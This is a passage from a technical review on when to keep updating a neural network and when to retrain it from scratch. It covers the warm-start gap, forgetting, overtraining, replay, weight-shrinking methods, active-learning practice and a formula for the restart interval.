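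The GPT experiment in *FIRE* supports this reading with the opposite case. It used a model with about 100 million weights, first trained on WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words from Wikipedia, or about one per weight. The model's performance on held-out text peaked and then worsened as it overfitted. The researchers continued training from the best version and from versions saved after 30,000 and 60,000 steps, on a mixture of WikiText and a larger collection of web pages. The later the starting point, the worse plain continuation did. FIRE's edit, with its settings fixed in advance, gave the lowest loss in every case and did only slightly worse when starting from the 60,000-step version. Shrink and perturb came in between, although the researchers had tuned its strength. So a small model that has overfitted a small collection can have something like the classifiers' problem.

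A full reset ended with a worse loss than plain continuation from all three starting points, though the gap narrowed with longer pre-training. In image classifiers, by contrast, new random weights usually beat a plain warm start. The FIRE paper's explanation is that the reset lost more by erasing everything the model knew than it gained by restoring plasticity. A fresh model may also have needed a longer second round of training than the experiment allowed.

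The evidence for a warm-start gap in large-scale pre-training is weak, though a small gap could still exist. The direct comparisons go up to about 10 billion weights and 600 billion tokens, and most involve a single update. TiC-LM includes many updates, but the gap it measures at equal token counts includes both forgetting and any effect of the starting weights.

### Long pre-training and later fine-tuning

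After pre-training a language model, developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and they have to do that again for each updated version. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pre-training can make fine-tuning less effective. They compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version with more pre-training scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks.

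Longer pre-training can make a language model harder to fine-tune. Researchers call this catastrophic overtraining and trace it to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change, including fine-tuning, as pre-training goes on. The damage differs from both forgetting and the warm-start gap, because a model can keep improving at predicting text while it becomes harder to adapt. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the role of the learning rate in this effect.

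This matters for updating because a model's token count grows with every round of continued training. TiC-LM's larger run ended at about 150 tokens per weight, while OLMo-1B finished at more than 2,000, so a model would need many more updates or much larger ones to reach that level. Developers with small models and plenty of text could reach it, though. Ibrahim et al. and Li et al. evaluated their models before any instruction tuning, so their results would not show this kind of damage. A developer should therefore fine-tune an updated model and a fresh one in the same way before comparing them.

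## Deciding when to start again from scratch

A developer who updates a model many times needs to notice when the updates stop working and to know whether the cause is forgetting, the warm-start gap or a failure to fit.

### A monitoring routine

1. Keep two test sets, one with examples from every earlier chunk and one from the latest. After each update, copy some of the latest test examples into the old set.
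2. Score the model on both sets before and after the update, class by class if there are classes. The "before" scores also show whether the update was better than doing nothing.
3. Record the accuracy, or the loss, on the data that the update trained on.
4. Run the whole process in miniature. Take a fixed tenth of every chunk and keep a small warm-started model up to date on it, with the same recipe as the real one. Every few updates, train another model from random weights on the same tenth and compare the two.

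The miniature run saves money, since a full-size run from scratch costs as much as a restart, and a developer who has paid for one may as well deploy the result. Both miniature models, one trained from scratch and one updated in stages, need to train on the same tenth of the data. The deployed model can't stand in for the updated one, because it has seen ten times as much data and would perform better for that reason alone. The miniature run is a better guide to whether a gap exists and is growing than to its exact size. Ash and Adams found the gap widened as data accumulated, so a tenth of the data may understate it.

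The table gives invented scores, in per cent, for three models with different faults.

| Measurement | Forgetting | Warm-start gap | Failure to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test set, before the update | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Old test set, after the update | 61 | 81 | 74 |
| New test set, after the update | 79 | 76 | 66 |
| Training accuracy | 99 | 99 | 85 |
| From scratch: old test set | 84 | 84 | 84 |
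| From scratch: new test set | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| From scratch: training accuracy | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The first step is to compare the updated network's training accuracy with that of a network trained from scratch. If it is much lower, the updated network is failing to fit its training data, and its test scores are of little use for diagnosing other problems. If training accuracy is fine but the score on old data has dropped since the last update, the network is forgetting and needs more replay. If neither has happened and the network trained from scratch still does better on both test sets, the cause is the warm-start gap. A developer can then try raising the learning rate or editing the weights before retraining from scratch.

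If the old data is gone, a run from scratch can train only on the latest chunk. Comparing the updated model with that run cannot measure the warm-start gap, but it does show whether the old weights are still worth keeping, as they were on Shen and colleagues' ImageNet stream.

A small test set can miss a small gap between an updated model and a retrained one. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* scored its models on 280 questions, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. Detecting a 5-point gap would have taken 951 questions, and a 2-point gap 5,944. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a one-point gap, which is realistic under a good training recipe, would need more than 20,000. Scoring takes little compute compared with training, which in the same study used about 600 times as much GPU time as all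 14,000 evaluations together.

### How many warm rebuilds a memory survives

That study updated a cartridge 13 times and compared it along the way with cartridges trained from scratch. A cartridge is a small set of stored vectors that a language model uses in place of a long text. Training changes the vectors but not the language model. The cartridge initially covered one patient's clinical record, and each update added another patient's. The updates replayed none, half or all of the training examples from earlier records. The table shows the results after the thirteenth update.

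| Procedure | Accuracy (%) | Difference from a fresh cartridge (points) | GPU-hours for this update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 35.0 | −11.4 | 0 |
| Warm start, no replay | 37.5 | −8.9 | 0.34 |
| Warm start, half replay | 51.8 | +5.4 | 2.62 |
| Warm start, full replay | 52.5 | +6.1 | 5.35 |
| Trained from scratch | 46.4 | 0 | 5.03 |

With half or full replay, the cartridge still worked after all 13 updates, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on how many it can handle. Half replay took about half as much compute as training a fresh cartridge. Full replay took slightly more than training a fresh one, although it may have produced a better cartridge.

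Without replay, 13 updates gave no measurable improvement over never updating. A second control started from the same initial cartridge as the updated one but trained on all the records, and it scored 49.3 per cent. The loss therefore came from the history of updates, not from the starting point.

The decline was also abrupt. The cartridge without replay was within about 2 points of a fresh one after the first, second, fourth and eighth updates, but almost 9 points behind after the thirteenth, so several good checks in a row did not guarantee that the next would be good. The experiment used one language model, one collection of records, one cartridge size and one random seed, and it tested no replay level between none and half.

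The study also tried postponing the rebuild by leaving the old text in place and giving the language model corrections alongside it, but this was a poor substitute. On questions that required combining two facts, and that the model got wrong from the outdated text, it used a single correction about a third of the time. When the correction was one of 512 updates pasted in together, the model used it less than a tenth of the time.

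### How fast the data changes

Abrupt changes in data damage a network's ability to learn more than gradual ones. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, a small perceptron had to memorise successive sets of random labels for handwritten digits. With abrupt switches, its training accuracy fell from 100 per cent to the level of guessing after about 50 sets. The researchers then changed the labels in steps, fading each old label into an even spread over all the classes and then into the new label. For a language task, they gradually reduced the share of examples sampled from the old task and increased the share from the new one.

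The step size ranged from 1 (an abrupt switch) to 0.02 (fifty small steps). With abrupt switches, performance dropped sharply after about 20 tasks on the digits and 12 on the language task. A step of 0.5 helped somewhat, and a step of 0.02 kept performance nearly perfect throughout.

Their explanation uses the loss landscape. A small change in the data moves the bottom of the network's current basin only a little, so the weights are still inside the basin and gradient descent can move them to the new bottom. They prove that this can continue through any total amount of change, provided each step is small enough, the basin is bowl-shaped near its bottom, and each change only slightly stretches or turns the landscape. A single large change can leave the weights outside the basin.

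Even when the labels changed gradually, the perceptron lost some accuracy after about 35 tasks. When the tasks rearranged image pixels instead, abrupt switching lowered accuracy by only about 10 per cent over 100 tasks, so there was little loss to prevent. A ResNet-18 with a penalty on squared weights handled abrupt label changes without any other help. The study compared gradual change with four ways of preserving plasticity, but not with a complete restart.

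When the data shifts suddenly, a developer who has stored old data can imitate a gradual shift by mixing old and new examples. With 1,000 examples per round and the share of new data rising by 10 percentage points each time, the first round would mix 900 old examples with 100 new ones, the next 800 with 200, and so on. This delays full adaptation by ten rounds. It also doesn't address the warm-start gap, which appears even when the data distribution doesn't change.

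### Repairing the weights at intervals

Shin and colleagues tested a compromise between never restarting and restarting at every update. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in 50 chunks, discarding each chunk after use. Every 10, 15 or 20 chunks, stopping after the fortieth, they partially restarted the network by shrinking its weights, which preserved some of what it had learned. They shrank the weights either uniformly, with added noise, or with DASH, which shrinks them by an amount that depends on their direction.

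Accuracy fell sharply at each shrink, because the network had only the current chunk of 1,000 images to recover with. It recovered quickly after DASH and finished well above a plain warm start, but struggled to recover after shrink and perturb and finished below the plain warm start. DASH did better at every interval and shrink factor tested, and its best interval was 15 chunks.

In another test, new images arrived at every epoch for 500 epochs, and training then continued for 500 more on the full set. Shin and colleagues applied each editing method every 50 epochs while images were arriving. DASH again converged faster and reached higher accuracy than shrink and perturb, which lost the speed advantage of the warm start. Both experiments show that editing at intervals can work, but neither compared it with editing at every arrival. The drops suggest leaving enough time and data between edits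 for the network to recover.

### What practitioners do

Active learning has the longest record of routine model updates, and the usual practice there has been to retrain from scratch after every round of labelling. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2018) started with 2 per cent of a dataset, added 2 per cent per round up to 50, and trained from scratch each round to avoid badly overfitting the earliest data. The 25 runs together process 13 times as much data per epoch as a single run on the final set. According to *Deep Active Learning for Computer Vision* (2022), most methods retrain from scratch in every cycle to protect accuracy, and fine-tuning on only the new labels can make the model drift away from the original. Pre-trained language models have changed this practice. *A Survey on Deep Active Learning* (2024) describes random re-initialisation as the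 traditional process and fine-tuning a pre-trained model as one of the main ones now.

Restarting from scratch may matter only in the early cycles. *Deep Active Learning* (2024) compared updating a network with retraining it from scratch on CIFAR-10, choosing the images about which the network was least certain. Networks trained from scratch were about 4 points better in the second and third cycles, but the difference then shrank to nothing. The paper still recommends restarting every time, though its results give little reason to do so in later cycles.

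Omar, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Harder*, turned this pattern into a rule. Their method retrains from scratch in every round until a measure of change stays below a threshold ε for k rounds in a row, then switches permanently to fine-tuning on all the labels. One such measure is the absolute change in validation accuracy between rounds. Suppose ε is 0.01, k is 3 and accuracy runs 0.70, 0.76, 0.79, 0.795, 0.80, 0.797. The changes are 0.06, 0.03, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.003, so the method switches after the last of these rounds. Requiring several small changes in a row prevents one uninformative batch of labels from triggering the switch.

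A rule for choosing between retraining and fine-tuning was tested on six text-classification tasks with three pre-trained language models. Each run started with 200 labels and added 32 in each of 25 rounds. Retraining meant returning to the original pre-trained weights, not to random ones. The rule's final scores were no worse than with constant retraining or constant fine-tuning, within a margin of 0.01. It saved up to 49 per cent of the retraining time.

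Fine-tuning throughout had the less visible drawback of poorer calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities matched reality less well. This could matter in active learning, where those probabilities often decide which examples to label next, but Omar and colleagues leave open whether it does. Their rule recovered much of the calibration that constant retraining gives. Basing the rule on the model's weights saved more time, while basing it on validation accuracy gave better calibration. The validation sets held between 477 and 1,596 labels, against a labelling budget of 1,000, so the method would be more expensive than that budget suggests for a developer who has to pay for every label.

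Omar and colleagues found that the disadvantage of updating shrank, which seems to contradict Ash and Adams, who found that it grew. Ash and Adams used a low fixed learning rate and no augmentation, while Omar and colleagues started from pre-trained models and stopped at 1,000 labels. Whether the gap grows or shrinks evidently depends on the set-up, which is a reason to measure it in your own.

The best kind of warm start varies too. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* studies the search for a good scientific instrument, in which each candidate design needs a network to interpret its readings. The researchers shared one network between all the designs and compared five ways of handling its weights whenever new simulated data arrived. The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

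| Treatment of the weights | Linear probes | Enzyme test | Spectrometer, 1 design variable | Spectrometer, 5 design variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Mix in 10% of the initial weights | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Mix in 25% of the initial weights | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Shrink to 0.6 and perturb | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Shrink to 0.3 and perturb | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

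Strong shrinking was the best choice for the linear probes and the worst for the spectrometer. The rankings are based on three runs each, or twelve for the probes, and the differences on the enzyme test are mostly within the margin of error. The paper recommends a small comparison on a few designs before the main search, because an exhaustive comparison would take more compute than the warm start saves.

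Keeping old data helped on the spectrometer, even though every design changed the task. The shared network, which continued from its previous weights and drew half of each minibatch from earlier designs, needed about 160,000 simulated events per design. A new network for each design, or a warm start without the old data, needed 320,000 to 350,000.

### Calculating a restart interval

If the gap grows steadily, a developer can calculate how often to restart. Let D be the extra cost of a restart over an ordinary update, and let g be the loss in value that each update adds. Suppose the developer restarts every n rounds. The fresh model loses nothing, the model after the first update loses g per round, the next loses 2g, and the last before the restart loses (n − 1)g. These add up to g × n(n − 1)/2, so the average cost per round is

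D/n + g(n − 1)/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative, −D/n² + g/2, to zero gives

n = √(2D/g)

With D = 100 and g = 2, the best interval is √100 = 10 rounds, at an average cost of 10 + 9 = 19. Restarting every 5 or every 20 rounds raises the average cost to 24. An interval that is wrong by a factor of two therefore adds only about a quarter, so rough estimates of D and g are good enough.

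Both quantities must be in the same unit. If the gap grows by 0.1 points per update and a point of accuracy is worth $20 between one update and the next, g is $2. The value of a point is usually the hardest number to find.

The formula assumes that the gap grows by the same amount each time, that a restart removes it completely and that D stays constant. But D rises as data accumulates, because a full run has more to process. If D doubles, the interval lengthens by a factor of about 1.4, so the developer should recalculate it at each restart.

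If the gap appears at the first update and then causes a fixed loss of b per round, the average cost becomes b + (D − b)/n. The developer should restart every time if b is greater than D, and never if b is smaller. If the gap is zero or negative, as it was for the cartridges with replay, restarting has no benefit. The language models in TiC-LM were close to this case, since with enough replay the updated models nearly matched freshly trained ones on older text.

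A sudden drop is the most dangerous exception, because a growth rate averaged over the early rounds would not predict it. The cartridge without replay would have shown a g of about zero for its first eight updates. A more flexible rule is to restart when the next round's expected loss exceeds the average cost per round since the last restart, including D. In the example, the average after nine rounds is 19.1 and the tenth round would lose 18, so the developer continues. After ten rounds the average is 19 and the next round would lose 20, so the developer restarts. This rule works for any gap that keeps growing, even unevenly.

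If the old data is gone, a restart can't bring back what the network learned from it, and the formula doesn't apply. When the data drifts, past gaps may not predict future ones. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) instead forecasts how the model will perform on future data, revising the forecast as new results come in, and weighs the cost of retraining against average performance over a chosen period. It compares retraining only with leaving the model as it is, so a developer who also updates the model would need a forecast for the updated version.

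### Matching the procedure to the conditions

| Old data | Shift and size of the new chunk | Compute budget | Procedure | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kept | Stationary, small chunk | Less than a full run | Cumulative training with the learning rate reset; shrink the weights first if the recipe is plain or early labels are unreliable | Miniature run from scratch; restart interval if the gap grows | Pawlak; Lyle and colleagues; Shin and colleagues |
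| All kept | New classes or a new domain | About half a full run | Cumulative training on a half-length schedule | Separate scores for old and new data | Verwimp and colleagues |
| All kept | Early labelling rounds, when each chunk is a large share of the data | Full runs are still cheap | Retrain each round, then switch to updates once accuracy steadies | Change in validation accuracy over several rounds | Omar and colleagues; *Deep Active Learning* |
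| All kept | Any shift, many updates | Fixed amount per update | Train on the new chunk plus a random sample of old data, balanced by class | Old-data scores, class by class | Prabhu and colleagues; *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* |
| All kept | Abrupt change of task | Time for several updates | Blend the new data in over several rounds | Training accuracy against a run from scratch | *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, on artificial tasks |
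| Web text, kept | Gradual, monthly chunks for a language model | Far less than a full run | Continue pre-training with about half old text and a low peak learning rate | Loss on older and current text | Li and colleagues |
| None | Stationary, small chunks | Any | Fine-tune on new data, with DASH every 10 to 20 chunks | Recovery after each edit | Shin and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 only |
| None | New classes | Any | Collect some examples of the old classes, then replay them or retrain | Scores when the model chooses among all classes | *A Methodology-Oriented Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Deep Neural Networks* |
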